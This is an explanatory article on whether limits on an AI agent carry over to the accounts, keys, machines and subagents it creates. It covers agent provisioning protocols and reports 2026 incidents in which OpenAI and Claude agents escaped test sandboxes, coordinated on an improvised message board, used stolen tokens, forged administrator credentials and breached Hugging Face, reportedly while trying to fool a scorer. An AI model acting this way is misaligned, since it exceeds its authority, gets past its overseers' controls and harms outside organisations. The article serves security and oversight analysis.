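# Transitive delegation: whether limits on an AI agent hold when it can create accounts, keys and subagents

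## What it means to limit an agent that can create other actors

In computer security, delegation means that one party lets another act on its behalf. It is transitive when the recipient can pass the authority on, so that parties the first one never dealt with end up acting for it. Administrators have handled transitive delegation between ordinary programs for decades. AI agents are programs in which a language model plans a task and carries it out by operating other software. They make delegation harder to follow because an agent may discover partway through a task that it needs an account, a key, a rented computer or a helper, and may then obtain it. The person who set the task may have granted authority only once, at the start. That first delegation is the root grant, and the problem of transitive delegation is whether its limits still bind everything the agent has since created.

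### Principals, credentials and a web shop

A principal is anything that a system can recognise and give permissions to, such as a person, a program or an agent. Programs often get their own identity, called a service account, so that a nightly backup, for example, doesn't have to run under the name of the employee who set it up. A principal proves its right to act with a credential, which is a secret or a signed token. A common kind is the API (application programming interface) key, a string of characters that a program sends with a request to another program. API keys are usually bearer tokens, meaning that they work for whoever holds them, so a key pasted into a chat log works for anyone who reads the log. To mint a credential is to create a new one using an existing one. A cloud instance, or simply a machine, is a computer, usually virtual, that a provider starts on request and rents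 out by time. A subagent is an agent that another agent launches to do part of its task.

In a hypothetical example, the owner of a small pottery business gives a coding agent one role (a named bundle of permissions) in her cloud account. The role lets the agent start and stop machines in one project, read and write the project's file storage, and issue or cancel keys to that storage. She also sets a cap of $200 a month on the cloud bill, which the provider enforces. Then she asks the agent to build a web shop and put it online.

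The agent registers an account with a separate hosting company, using the business's e-mail address, on a plan that bills at the end of the month. It creates two keys. The storage key, from the cloud provider, lets the shop load its photographs of pots. The publishing key, from the hosting company, lets its holder publish new versions of the site. The agent starts a machine to run the order database, then launches three subagents: a page designer, which gets the publishing key; a database builder, which works under the agent's own cloud role; and a tester, which gets a web browser but no credentials.

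Nothing has gone wrong so far, and the owner may well be pleased, but she can no longer tell from the role she granted what the agent is able to do.

### Permission and authority

A permission is an action that a system's rules allow a principal to perform directly. Authority is everything the principal can bring about, directly or through others that act for it. Authority can include actions that the principal has no permission to perform. For example, the agent's role does not include reading the business's backups, but every new machine in this project runs under an existing service account that can read them. The agent therefore has the authority to read the backups, because it can start a machine and run a program on it that fetches them.

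Services make two checks when a request arrives. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) defines authentication as confirming who is asking, and authorization as determining what that party may do. The cloud provider can get both right for the machine in the example, because it recognises the service account and the service account may read backups. But it has not checked whether the owner meant the agent to have them. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, makes the central point that an agent's valid credential does not show whether the right person delegated this particular action for this task.

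### The delegation graph

Stating the question precisely requires a delegation graph, which records which principal created or empowered which other principal, credential or resource. Its points include the owner, the agent, the keys and the machine, and an arrow runs from each principal to whatever it created or empowered. Surapani and colleagues draw a similar graph in five layers, which run from the human user to the organisation that deploys the agent, the main agent, its subagents and finally the tools. They warn that the graph need not be a simple chain, since authority can branch and merge. They also separate it from a second graph, which records where information came from and where it can flow. An e-mail inbox appears in both graphs because the agent needs authority to read it and strangers can write instructions into it.

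Let P(x) be the permissions of any point x in the delegation graph, and let L be the set of actions the owner is willing to allow. A limit on the root grant guarantees that P(agent) lies within L. The question is whether P(x) also lies within L for every x reachable from the agent by following the arrows.

The answer is yes if each giver passes on no more than it holds, a property known as attenuation. Starting from the agent, each recipient's permissions then fall within its giver's, so none extend beyond L. Surapani and colleagues expect every delegation in a well-formed system to have this property. But if even one giver passes on more than it holds, the guarantee fails for everything beyond that arrow. The shop's machine, which has access to the backups, is at the end of such an arrow.

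Limits on totals need separate treatment because subagents can each stay within their limits and still exceed the owner's budget together. Suppose the agent tells each of its three subagents to spend no more than $200. Even if each limit is no looser than the owner's, so that attenuation holds at each delegation, the subagents can together spend $600, which exceeds the budget. Information poses a similar problem, because two facts that are harmless apart may be sensitive together. Surapani and colleagues name "aggregation bounds" as one of the two principal gaps in current mechanisms, though they discuss aggregation in terms of information flow, not money.

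The graph can also change after the owner sets a limit. On Tuesday she can in principle list what her agent has created so far, but a limit she sets on Monday has to hold for whatever the agent could create, which is a much larger set.

### How authority spreads

The database builder is a subagent that works under the agent's own cloud role, so it inherits every rule the provider applies to that role. If both use the same credential, the provider may be unable to tell them apart. The limit then applies to both, but it may be hard to find out later which of them deleted a table. Inheritance can also be more complicated. Surapani and colleagues point out that subagents may have hidden prompts, separate memories and their own credentials, and that their authority can drift as a result.

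When an agent passes on authority by creating a key or token, the issuer's rules determine how much passes. The cloud provider might issue a storage key that covers one folder for an hour, or one that covers everything until somebody cancels it. Some token designs let a holder narrow the authority it passes on but not widen it. Because the key is separate from the agent that asked for it, it can keep working in somebody else's hands after the agent shuts down. The machine got its authority this way too. The agent used its cloud credential to start it, and the provider then issued the machine tokens for the service account, under a rule that did not depend on what the agent itself could read.

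The hosting account is different because the owner never had an account with the hosting company, so she had nothing there to delegate. The company gave the agent the same access it gives any new customer, under its own terms, and does not know about the $200 cap. South and colleagues write more generally that whoever deploys an agent can block websites or monitor its actions, but these measures do not communicate the agent's limits to the service at the other end. In their hypothetical example, a physician's agent logs in to a telemedicine portal with a basic login. The portal treats the agent as able to do everything a physician can and opens every patient record to it, including a video that the text-only agent cannot process. The agent then produces a diagnosis without the video.

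They propose a delegation credential that the user signs and the agent presents. An outside service could use it to verify that it is dealing with an agent, whom the agent represents, and which actions that person has permitted. For purchases, they would have a booking service store the payment card and enforce a spending limit, instead of having the user paste the card number into a prompt and ask the agent to keep to a budget. The user's limits would then apply at the outside service, provided that the service asks for the credential and honours it. A hosting company that opens an account for any working e-mail address has no need to do either.

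An agent can also combine these routes. The publishing key was minted, but from an account that came from outside, so no rule at the cloud provider applies to it. The tester inherited no credentials, but it can use its browser to register for a new account.

| What now exists | Source of its authority | What it can do | Who can switch it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosting account | New, from the hosting company | Publish sites, order extras, run up a bill | The hosting company; anyone with the password or the business's mailbox |
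| Storage key | Minted with the cloud role | Read and write the shop's files, for any holder | The cloud provider; the owner; any holder of the cloud role |
| Publishing key | Minted from the hosting account | Replace the live site, for any holder | The hosting company; anyone who can log in to the hosting account |
| Machine | Started with the cloud role; runs under a service account | Run programs, read the backups | The cloud provider; the owner; any holder of the cloud role |
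| Page designer | Inherits the publishing key | Replace the live site | The agent; whoever runs the agent software |
| Database builder | Inherits the whole cloud role | Everything the agent can do in the cloud | The agent; whoever runs the agent software |
| Tester | Inherits a browser | Visit websites and register on them | The agent; whoever runs the agent software |

Suppose the owner deletes the cloud role. The agent and the database builder lose cloud access, at the latest when their current sessions expire. The machine keeps running and costing money because it works under the service account. The storage key may still work, depending on whether the provider ties keys to the role that issued them. The page designer can still replace the live site. The hosting account is still open and its bill is growing, and the owner can close it only if she knows it exists.

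### Capability, power and the case for permissions

A good deal of the wider debate about AI risk depends on whether such limits work. Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor rest much of their case on them in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025). They think that talk of superintelligence conflates capability with power, which they define as "the ability to modify one's environment". In the scenario that people fear, growing capability first gives AI systems more and more power, and that power then leads to a loss of human control. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that capabilities will probably increase indefinitely, so avoiding this outcome means interrupting one of the two steps. On their account, those who expect superintelligence are pessimistic about preventing the first step and focus on alignment, which means making the system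 itself unwilling to act against human interests. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather keep capable systems from gaining the power.

They propose mostly old tools. One is least privilege, a standard computer security principle that gives each actor only the access its task requires. Others are access controls, audits, monitoring, circuit breakers that halt a system when it crosses a threshold, and designs that let people reverse what a machine has done. They do not want a human to approve every action, since the human would start approving actions without checking them or the firm would lose out to a less careful competitor. They also expect organisations to extend trust gradually. For example, if a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible tried to steal them, its makers would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone gave it important work.

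In September 2025, the newsletter AI as Normal Technology restated the idea that many of the limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, and should, so that the system cannot overcome them by improving its own design. It added that control without alignment "doesn't even seem particularly hard".

However clever the pottery agent becomes, it cannot spend more than $200 at a cloud provider that refuses charges above that limit, unless it finds a flaw in the provider's software.

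Some permissions let an agent get more permissions. Under least privilege, the owner grants only what the task requires, but building and hosting a shop requires an account, some keys and a machine. She could follow the principle exactly and still be unable to tell from the agent's role what it can reach. Least privilege, as people usually apply it, caps permissions. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument depends on a cap on power, which is much closer to authority, and it is hard to cap an agent that can extend its own authority. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, has asked how people can keep power for ever over entities far more powerful than themselves, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. The objection here requires only an agent competent enough to fill in a registration form.

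Narayanan and Kapoor could reasonably answer that an agent cannot create an account on its own. Each time, some company's system has to accept the registration, issue the key or start the machine, and that system is external to the agent in the sense they mean. The agent's power can still have limits, then, but several parties with different interests control them. The hosting company wants customers, and it sees only a new sign-up, while the agent's owner would want it to see the latest step in a chain of delegation that began with her.

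The authors' views have since changed, though mostly on other questions. Their *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026) argues for making society better able to withstand harm and against heavy restrictions on which models companies may release. It focuses on people who misuse AI and does not address agents' permissions, but one of its points applies to them too. It calls restrictions on models brittle because they rely on a single chokepoint, and an owner who relies on the root grant alone has the same problem.

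The larger change came in September 2026, after hundreds of OpenAI's agents got onto the internet during an evaluation and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In AI as Normal Technology's *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, Narayanan and Kapoor write that controlling AI agents is "not a solved problem", though they had earlier said it "doesn't even seem particularly hard". They maintain that known methods would have prevented the break-in, but they admit they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and they now think control will keep pace with capabilities only if people invest in it. They still hold their main position, that extra effort can be expected to achieve more in control than in alignment. They also take some comfort that the agents' misbehaviour came to light while the agents were far from causing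 serious harm and bad at hiding what they had done.

Their admission about precautions matters more when an agent can create other actors. However careful the pottery owner is with the cloud role, her precautions cover only the part of the graph that runs through her cloud provider. For the rest, she depends on whether the hosting company, and every other firm that might give her agent an account or a key, has taken precautions.

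## How agents obtain accounts, keys, machines and subagents

Cloudflare hosts and protects websites. Until the spring of 2026, an agent that needed a Cloudflare account normally had to ask a person to open one. On 30 April, Cloudflare (2026) announced that agents could create an account for a user, start a paid subscription, register a domain (a web address such as example.com) and receive a token for putting code online. Cloudflare designed the protocol for this with the payments company Stripe, which offers it to developers as Stripe Projects.

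### Accounts through Cloudflare and Stripe

The user installs Stripe's command-line tool, logs in to Stripe and tells her coding agent what to build. The protocol then has three parts, which Cloudflare calls discovery, authorization and payment.

In discovery, the agent runs a command that returns a machine-readable catalogue of services. It chooses from the catalogue based on the user's request, and the user doesn't need to have heard of any of the providers.

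Authorization begins when the agent requests one of the services. Stripe vouches to Cloudflare for the identity of the logged-in user. If her e-mail address has no Cloudflare account, Cloudflare creates one and returns an API token, which Stripe's tool stores where the agent can use it. If she already has an account, Cloudflare asks her to approve access through OAuth, a standard that lets a user give a program access to her account without sharing her password. Asking only existing customers for approval makes some sense, since a new account has nothing in it to steal, but the agent can still publish from a new account and spend through it.

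Stripe sends Cloudflare a payment token in place of the user's card details, so the agent never sees the card number. At launch, Stripe capped spending at $100 a month for each provider unless the user changed the limit. The March version of Stripe's agreement with providers forbids them to try to use a payment token after it has been revoked (Stripe, 2026).

Cloudflare learns who the customer is and receives a way to charge her, but nothing in this exchange describes the agent. The spending cap is the only one of the customer's limits that applies to the new account.

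A few steps still require a person. Cloudflare wrote that a human must accept its terms of service, and the agent asks for a payment method if Stripe has none on file. InfoQ's *Cloudflare and Stripe Let AI Agents Create Accounts, Buy Domains, and Deploy* lists four actions that require a human: logging in to Stripe, accepting terms, setting up billing, and deciding whether to merge the agent's code into the main version.

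The second of these is weaker than it sounds, because Stripe documents an option, `--accept-tos`, that accepts a provider's terms without prompting, and another that answers confirmation prompts automatically. It lists agents among the intended users of such options. Its command reference includes an example that adds a chosen plan from an analytics company with prompts switched off and the terms accepted. The user may well have agreed beforehand, but the command would look the same if she hadn't.

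The spending cap also doesn't stop the agent from buying the wrong thing if the price is under the cap. InfoQ quotes a Hacker News commenter who noticed that in Cloudflare's demonstration video, the user asks for superseal.club but the agent registers superseal.cc.

### How the protocol changed after launch

Stripe Projects grew quickly. It had 49 providers when Stripe's product lead, Banna, wrote *Stripe Projects adds new agent integrations, more providers, and custom developer controls*. By November 2026 Stripe listed more than 60, including providers of databases, hosting, email, telephone services and AI models. Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud were not among them, and InfoQ reported that all three still required a human to create an account.

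Sources describe the spending cap differently. Kernel's *Stripe Projects*, a guide from a company that rents out cloud browsers, warns that the default is often $50 a month. Stripe's current documentation gives no default, but explains that a "global" limit applies to each provider separately, so a user who sets $100 and connects three providers can pay $300. Lahtinen (2026), in *Your agent can now provision Prisma Postgres through Stripe*, written for the database company Prisma, itself a provider, wrongly describes a single cap across everything in a project. A user who relied on that description could set a $100 limit and let her agent add more providers without realising that each one added another $100 to what she could be charged.

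She can follow Stripe's recommendation and give each provider its own limit, so that the limits add up to her budget. But the command that changes a limit can also take the new amount without prompts, and Stripe's documentation doesn't mention any check that a person typed it. An agent that can run Stripe's tool may therefore be able to raise its own spending limit.

Something similar applies to the named environments that Stripe added to keep test work apart from the live product. Banna writes that agents start in the development environment so that one that goes "off-script" won't reach production. But according to the documentation, agents use the same commands as people, and one command switches to the production environment and another fetches its credentials. Starting in development is a useful default that will prevent some accidents, but it doesn't stop an agent that tries to reach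 the production database.

Once the user connects a provider, the connection stays authorised until she removes it, and new projects under the same Stripe account can reuse it. It can easily outlast the task she originally had in mind.

At launch, Stripe and Cloudflare promised a fuller specification. Mestci (2026) reports on a talk by Stripe's product lead in *Stripe*, a post on the blog of the hosting company Render. At the time of the talk, Mestci writes, Stripe had not yet published the specification but planned to do so later in the summer. She describes three kinds of object in the protocol: an account with a provider, a service that the provider sells, and a resource, which is the particular database or site that the provider creates and returns credentials for. Each provider builds a small set of web endpoints for these, including one that creates accounts without a browser.

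By November Stripe was also testing a Provisioning API with selected companies that want to build the same functions into their own products. Its rules are much stricter. Stripe's *Integrate the Provisioning API into your platform* says developers should keep coding agents from calling the interface directly and should get fresh approval from a user before they connect a provider, create or remove a resource, replace its credentials or raise a spending limit. If the price or terms change between approval and purchase, they should ask again. The platform is responsible for following these rules. In Stripe's examples, the request that creates a resource has no field for proof of approval, so it would look the same whether or not a user had approved it.

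### Accounts by other routes

In June 2026 Cloudflare introduced temporary accounts, which an agent can obtain without a user. If an agent with no Cloudflare login tries to put a site online with Wrangler, Cloudflare's command-line tool, Wrangler prints an instruction to retry with the option `--temporary`. Cloudflare then creates an account, supplies an API token and returns a link for the agent to pass to a human (Chatterjee, Martinho and Irvine-Broque, *Temporary Cloudflare Accounts for AI agents*). The human has 60 minutes to claim the account, together with any databases in it. If nobody claims it, Cloudflare deletes it. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in a piece with the same title, reports that he had GPT-5.5 build and deploy a small application this way and that it worked as advertised.

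An agent can use a temporary account without its user knowing that the option exists. Cloudflare's *Temporary accounts for AI agent deployments* (2026) suggests that users log out, ask their agent to build something and let it follow the output of Wrangler, Cloudflare's command-line tool. The Wrangler update gave agents that already used the tool a new place to publish, so an owner who had listed everything her agent could create would have had to revise the list that day.

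An agent with a browser can fill in an ordinary sign-up form as a person would. It gives an e-mail address, a password and perhaps a telephone number. If it passes any identity checks, it receives a full customer account that lasts until somebody closes it. The company's terms set the account's limits, as they did for the pottery shop's hosting account. Stripe's catalogue includes e-mail and telephone services, so an agent may be able to use Stripe to get the e-mail address it needs to sign up elsewhere.

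OAuth has its own automatic registration, but it registers software rather than opening a customer account. A program must be registered with a service before it can ask users for access. Developers used to arrange this by hand. Under RFC 7591, an internet standard from 2015, the program can send its name and the web address to which users should return after approving, and the service replies with a client ID and sometimes a secret. The service decides whether the secret expires and whether registration is open to anyone. The client ID usually only lets the program ask for access to data, which each user then approves or refuses.

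WorkOS, which sells login software to other companies, brought account creation and OAuth together in auth.md, an open protocol it released in May 2026. A service publishes a file of instructions for agents, and WorkOS's *For apps* describes three ways for them to register:

- The agent registers anonymously and gets limited permissions at once, for instance to read but not to write. A user can claim the registration later.
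- The agent gives a user's e-mail address and gets nothing until she signs in and confirms a six-digit code.
- The company that runs the agent, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, signs a statement of who the user is, and the service accepts it if it trusts that company. By default the service refuses the statement if the user last logged in more than an hour ago, so that an agent can't keep registering on the strength of an old login.

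Once a user has confirmed an agent, the agent's access token contains one ID for its registration and another for the user, according to WorkOS's *Agent Registration*. This improves on the sign-up page because the service can tell that it is dealing with an agent and on whose behalf. South and colleagues asked for this, but they also wanted the credential to list the actions that the user had permitted. In auth.md, the service chooses the permissions instead, and it gives fewer to agents that no user has confirmed.

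### Keys

An agent that has an account can often get keys without going back to the user. Many services have a management interface for creating them. At AWS, a program with the right permission can create an access key for a user in the account, and the key carries that user's permissions. If the program can create keys for other users, a new key may carry permissions that its old key lacked. AWS access keys don't expire, so they work until somebody deactivates or deletes them. Keys for Google Cloud's service accounts don't expire by default either.

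Some services aimed at agents issue narrower keys. A Kernel key covers a single project. WorkOS lets each service choose between short-lived access tokens and durable API keys, and set how long either lasts. A credential issued through Stripe's Provisioning API has an expiry time only if the provider sets one. The user doesn't set the limits in any of these cases. A user who wants her agent's keys to stop working tonight needs a provider that offers this, or she has to cancel them herself.

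An agent with a refresh token can also keep its access after a short-lived access token expires, because it can exchange the refresh token for a new access token for as long as the issuer honours it. Kernel gives new accounts both tokens, and WorkOS has a similar arrangement. Expiry still limits theft, since a thief who copies only the access token soon loses the use of it.

Stripe's tool keeps an encrypted copy of each key and also writes the keys in plain text to a file, usually called `.env`, on the user's computer. It sets the file's permissions so that only the user's login can read it, which keeps out other people who use the computer. But a coding agent and anything it starts on that computer normally run under the same login, so they can normally read the keys too.

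### Machines

E2B rents out sandboxes, which are isolated virtual machines for running code. Yip's *E2B sandboxes are now available through Stripe Projects* describes a setup in which the agent runs one command to obtain an E2B key and can then create sandboxes, run programs in them and take snapshots with no human involved. Each sandbox can run for up to 24 hours, but this limit doesn't apply to the key, so an agent that needs longer can start another sandbox.

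On the large clouds, a machine can also have its own identity. Whoever starts the machine attaches a role (at AWS) or a service account (at Google Cloud) to it. Programs on the machine can then request temporary credentials for that identity from the metadata service, at an address that works only from inside the machine. The credentials last for an hour or a few hours, and the cloud supplies new ones for as long as the machine runs. With this design, developers no longer need to copy long-lived passwords onto servers, where other people used to find them.

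It also makes the machine a separate principal from the agent that started it, which is how the pottery shop's machine could read the backups. At AWS, a user needs a permission called PassRole to attach a role to a machine, and Google Cloud has an equivalent called actAs. Administrators can use these permissions to control which identities an agent may attach. But neither cloud's check compares the identity's permissions with the agent's own, so the pottery shop's agent could pass the check and still start a machine that can do more than the agent's role allows.

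### Subagents

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, can start subagents, and developers can give their own software the same ability with the Claude Agent SDK (software development kit). Anthropic's *Subagents in the SDK* describes subagents as separate instances that the main agent can run in parallel, each with its own instructions. The main agent launches them through a tool called Agent, which the developer has to allow. The main agent only has to provide a task description, and no outside company has to agree.

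The developer can give each subagent a list of tools. In Anthropic's example, a documentation reviewer can read and search files but has no tool for changing them. If the developer leaves the list out, the subagent "inherits every tool available to subagents", according to Anthropic's documentation, as quoted in Kelly's *Subagent Permissions Are Inherited by Default* on the blog of the software vendor Waxell. Anthropic says Claude Code also comes with a general-purpose subagent that has all of these tools, although users can block particular built-in types in their settings. Subagents can apparently launch further subagents, since Kelly reports that the SDK's default depth limit is three levels.

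Limiting a subagent's tools is a sensible precaution, but it doesn't determine which credentials the subagent can reach. Unless it is isolated, a subagent that can run commands on the user's computer runs them under her login, so it can open the `.env` file and use any key in it. Even the documentation reviewer could read the keys if no rule blocked that file. It has no tool for using them, but it could include them in its report to the main agent.

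An agent can also start a helper outside the product it runs in. E2B supplies sandbox templates for Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and other coding agents, so an agent with an E2B key could launch a second agent in one of these sandboxes. The rules in the settings on the user's laptop wouldn't apply in the sandbox unless the first agent, or whoever prepared the sandbox, copied them there. Stopping the session on the laptop might not stop the second agent.

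The table shows what the user can count on in each channel, with accounts split by how the agent got them.

| Channel | Lifetime | Limits that carry over from the user | Who can revoke it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account through Stripe Projects | Until somebody closes it | Spending cap, separately for each provider | The provider; the user, who can also withdraw the payment method |
| Temporary Cloudflare account | 60 minutes, or permanent if a human claims it | None | Cloudflare; after a claim, also its new owner |
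| Account from a sign-up page | Until somebody closes it | None | The provider; anyone who can log in |
| Key | Set by the issuer; often no expiry | Only those the issuer builds into the key | The issuer; anyone with permission to manage the account's keys |
| Machine | Until somebody stops it; up to 24 hours for an E2B sandbox | On large clouds, which identities the agent may attach | The cloud provider; anyone with permission to stop the account's machines |
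| Subagent in the same product | Usually until its task ends | The product's tool rules; keys on the computer may still be within reach | The user or the main agent, by stopping it |

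## Cases and tests in which agents gained authority they were not given

During 2026, agents also took authority that nobody had offered them, unlike in the channels described so far, where somebody chose to offer the account, key, machine or subagent. An agent can use a credential it finds, such as a token that its owner published by mistake. It can also create a new principal, such as an extra administrator, or exploit a software flaw to make a system do something its own rules forbid.

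Agents have combined these methods, but each needs a different fix. Cancelling a found credential stops everyone from using it, but an administrator account created with that credential keeps working until somebody finds and deletes it. A software flaw stays open until somebody repairs it, even if every account and key that agents obtained through it is gone.

### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

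The best-documented case is the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, each published a technical report on it in August. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three researchers worked at OpenAI's offices for six days. They studied about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, mostly with the help of other AI agents, which they warn were often unreliable. OpenAI could redact non-public information. The investigation covered events only up to 13 July, so OpenAI is the only source for later events and the clean-up figures.

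The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a known software vulnerability into a working attack. Most ran on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI put each agent in a sandbox without direct internet access and meant it to work alone. It gave the agents a shared credential for Artifactory so that they could install software. Artifactory is a package store made by JFrog, which OpenAI ran on its own network, and it could fetch files from outside. The agents had no permission to reach the internet, but Artifactory might do it for them, much as the pottery shop's agent could read the backups by starting a machine.

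The first signs came two months earlier, in training tasks that had nothing to do with hacking. On 8 May, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using Google Drive links that it couldn't open. It tried and failed to reach them through Artifactory, leaving a file there. On 12 May, another agent left a note in Artifactory asking for a missing file. Other agents found such notes and added their own, so the package store also became a message board. The agents didn't need to exploit a flaw to do this, because their shared credential already let them write to the store.

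On 26 May, agents in a run that had some internet access found six Hugging Face tokens that users had exposed publicly. The agents used the tokens to create a repository and launch a small program on Hugging Face that relayed web requests. They then used a second person's account to launch another relay through the first. The repository and relays belonged to strangers' accounts, so anyone who looked up the owners would have found people who knew nothing about them. OpenAI has no evidence that this episode led to the July break-in.

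### The first clean-up

On the evening of 26 June, agents exploited a flaw in Artifactory to turn the shared credential into an administrator's token. Within 25 minutes they had used it to create two users with administrator rights. They later added plugins that let them run commands on the service.

A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run that was using Artifactory as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. The agents kept their access for another week, until their traffic crashed Artifactory late on 4 July. Responders found an unauthorised user, unauthorised repositories and the plugins only after the crash.

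OpenAI took the service offline on 5 July and revoked the agents' credentials. Early on 6 July it brought a rebuilt Artifactory online. By then OpenAI had blocked the vulnerable paths and stopped giving the shared credential to new workloads. The cyber tests resumed on 7 July.

At 00:06 UTC on 8 July, less than two days after the rebuild, agents reached the internet again through a different flaw. They gained less than in June because they did not yet have administrator rights. On 9 July they obtained anonymous access tokens valid for a year, far longer than any of their runs, and tried unsuccessfully to use them to gain administrator rights.

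The rebuild had removed the accounts, the keys and the flaw behind them, but it had left the model unchanged. OpenAI had trained that model during the weeks when a message board and a route to the internet were available. On 8 July, its agents started a new board by another method. OpenAI admits that the leaders responsible for incident response had not understood the significance of the first board.

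### Sharing credentials

According to METR, about 1,200 agents used the new board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had launched the agents separately, so none was a subagent of another, and a rule that subagents inherit their parent's restrictions would not have applied between them. When one agent posted a bearer token, the others could use it too.

On 10 July, an agent found Hugging Face tokens in a public dataset and posted them. OpenAI counts 14, all with write access to Hugging Face, while METR, describing the same discovery, mentions two working credentials. Agents also tried to open their own Hugging Face accounts that day. OpenAI told METR that it had not seen any of these attempts succeed, and Hugging Face rejected some of the agents' requests as coming from bots. But the tokens allowed the agents to act as existing users.

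They used these identities to request access to restricted datasets, and a few of the requests succeeded. One agent chose one stolen token over others because its account looked more established and so more likely to win approval. Access obtained this way would look authorised, because somebody with the right to approve the request had approved it, though the access went to the wrong party.

The rest of the attack went much further. On 11 July, agents uploaded a malicious dataset that made Hugging Face's servers disclose credentials for its internal systems, and others then found a way to run commands on those servers. In all, they ran code on 41 of them and downloaded four private code repositories. They also made new principals and credentials inside Hugging Face:

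- They started pods in two connected clusters. A pod is the unit in which Kubernetes, a system for managing programs across many machines, runs software, and it usually has a service account of its own.
- They used a key taken from Hugging Face to enrol an outside machine in the company's private network, which then treated that machine as one of its own.
- They forged a token with Hugging Face's own signing material and used it to download a private file from a user's account.

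It took the agents less than 13 hours to get from running code in one pod to administrator-level access across several clusters.

Many of the agents recognised that they were exceeding their authority. "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra," one wrote in its reasoning. METR found that such remarks rarely changed what the agents did, though the agents sometimes asked one another for permission. One agent considered e-mailing a dataset's owner to request access and asked the board to consent or veto. Another vetoed the e-mail as social engineering, and the first agent dropped the plan. In a different case, an agent obtained credentials for a cloud service, saw no objection on the board to using them outside Hugging Face, and concluded that it was free to see what they could reach. The agents had created their own approval process, but none of them had the right to approve access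 to somebody else's systems.

OpenAI describes the agents as looking for solutions to their tasks, but METR thinks they were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. An AI-assisted analysis of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour also found that 66 showed a broader interest in obtaining shared infrastructure or credentials. METR did not have time to check these labels carefully, but they suggest that many agents sought access in case it proved useful.

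### The signing key and the second clean-up

On 13 July, agents used another flaw to run code inside Artifactory and take its signing key, which lets anyone who holds it create valid tokens. The agents created an administrator token, and Artifactory accepted it. By then many of the agents on the board had stopped running, for reasons METR couldn't establish, and Hugging Face shut out the rest the same day.

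The signing key remained usable after the earlier agents stopped running. On 19 July, agents in a separate run, based on a different internal model, found the key material and code for forging tokens in a part of Artifactory's cache that anyone could read without logging in. They decrypted the key and used it to create a new administrator token. The earlier agents had not launched these agents, and nobody had deliberately given them the key, but they gained the earlier agents' authority. OpenAI notes that the agents did not need to leave hidden software in the system because they could create new administrator credentials at any time.

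That day agents also took control of the cluster that Artifactory ran on and read 956 secrets from a cloud service that OpenAI uses to store them. They created load balancers, which direct incoming traffic, and this may have exposed some internal systems to the internet. A monitoring alert came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the test runs at 17:37.

In the first hours of 20 July, they terminated six pods that models had created, disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages, and removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created. OpenAI's list of key events gives a creation date for only one administrator account after the July rebuild. The rebuilt service started afresh, and agents first regained administrator rights on 13 July, so the 22 accounts probably date from the week before their removal. OpenAI doesn't say which agent created each account, and this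 is hard to establish when agents share credentials.

OpenAI's responders also found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an outside account. They asked Hugging Face about the credentials and learned that it had already replaced two, so the old ones no longer worked. The overlap helped both companies realise that they were investigating the same incident. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reports that the company rebuilt the compromised machines, replaced the affected credentials and began replacing others as a precaution. It did this without knowing whose agents had attacked it. For a week after Hugging Face had shut the agents out, neither company could see the whole delegation graph.

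| What agents gained | How they gained it | What responders did about it |
|---|---|---|
| Use of strangers' Hugging Face accounts | Found credentials | Hugging Face replaced affected tokens and advised users to replace theirs |
| Two administrator users, 26 June | A flaw, then new principals | OpenAI took Artifactory offline and rebuilt it |
| Internet access, 8 July | A different flaw | OpenAI restricted network access and removed Artifactory from the research sandboxes, from 20 July |
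| Administrator token, 13 July | Another flaw, which exposed the signing key | The key still worked on 19 July |
| New administrator token, 19 July | The signing key, found in the cache | OpenAI started a full rebuild of the cluster and its storage |
| 22 administrator accounts and six pods | New principals | OpenAI removed the accounts and terminated the pods |

Shutting down the models took longer. OpenAI's teams reported by 23 July that they had stopped everything running on the research model's family, but on 29 July they found and shut down one more version that had seen little use.

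### Incidents at Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute

OpenAI's first disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports that Claude models had reached the internet during tests and gained unauthorised access to real systems at three organisations. According to Lowenstein Sandler's *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents*, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in which a model could have obtained internet access and found six affected runs, or roughly one in 23,500.

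The Claude models had more reason than OpenAI's agents to treat the systems they reached as part of the exercise. eWeek's *Claude AI Models Compromised Real Systems After Test Environment Was Misconfigured* (2026) explains that the models were asked to break into simulated systems and were told that they had no internet access, but the test environment was connected. In the transcripts from OpenAI's agents that METR checked for similar reasoning, no agent had concluded that hacking Hugging Face was an intended part of its task.

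The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, also found agents taking unsanctioned actions in its cyber tests. In July 2026, agents took 19 such actions across 10 of 122 runs. That rate, about 8% of runs, can't be compared directly with Anthropic's, because Anthropic counted runs in which a model got into a real organisation's systems. METR cites the institute's incident report when it notes that other companies' agents have also set up improvised message boards.

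### Tests of replication

Before these incidents, the closest evidence came from tests of whether a model could copy itself to new computers and keep running there. To do that without help, it would have to gain things such as an account, money and a machine. In April 2025, Black, Stickland and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute published RepliBench, which divides this ability into 86 tasks in 20 groups. The tasks cover obtaining resources, obtaining a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), installing a copy on another machine, and keeping it running.

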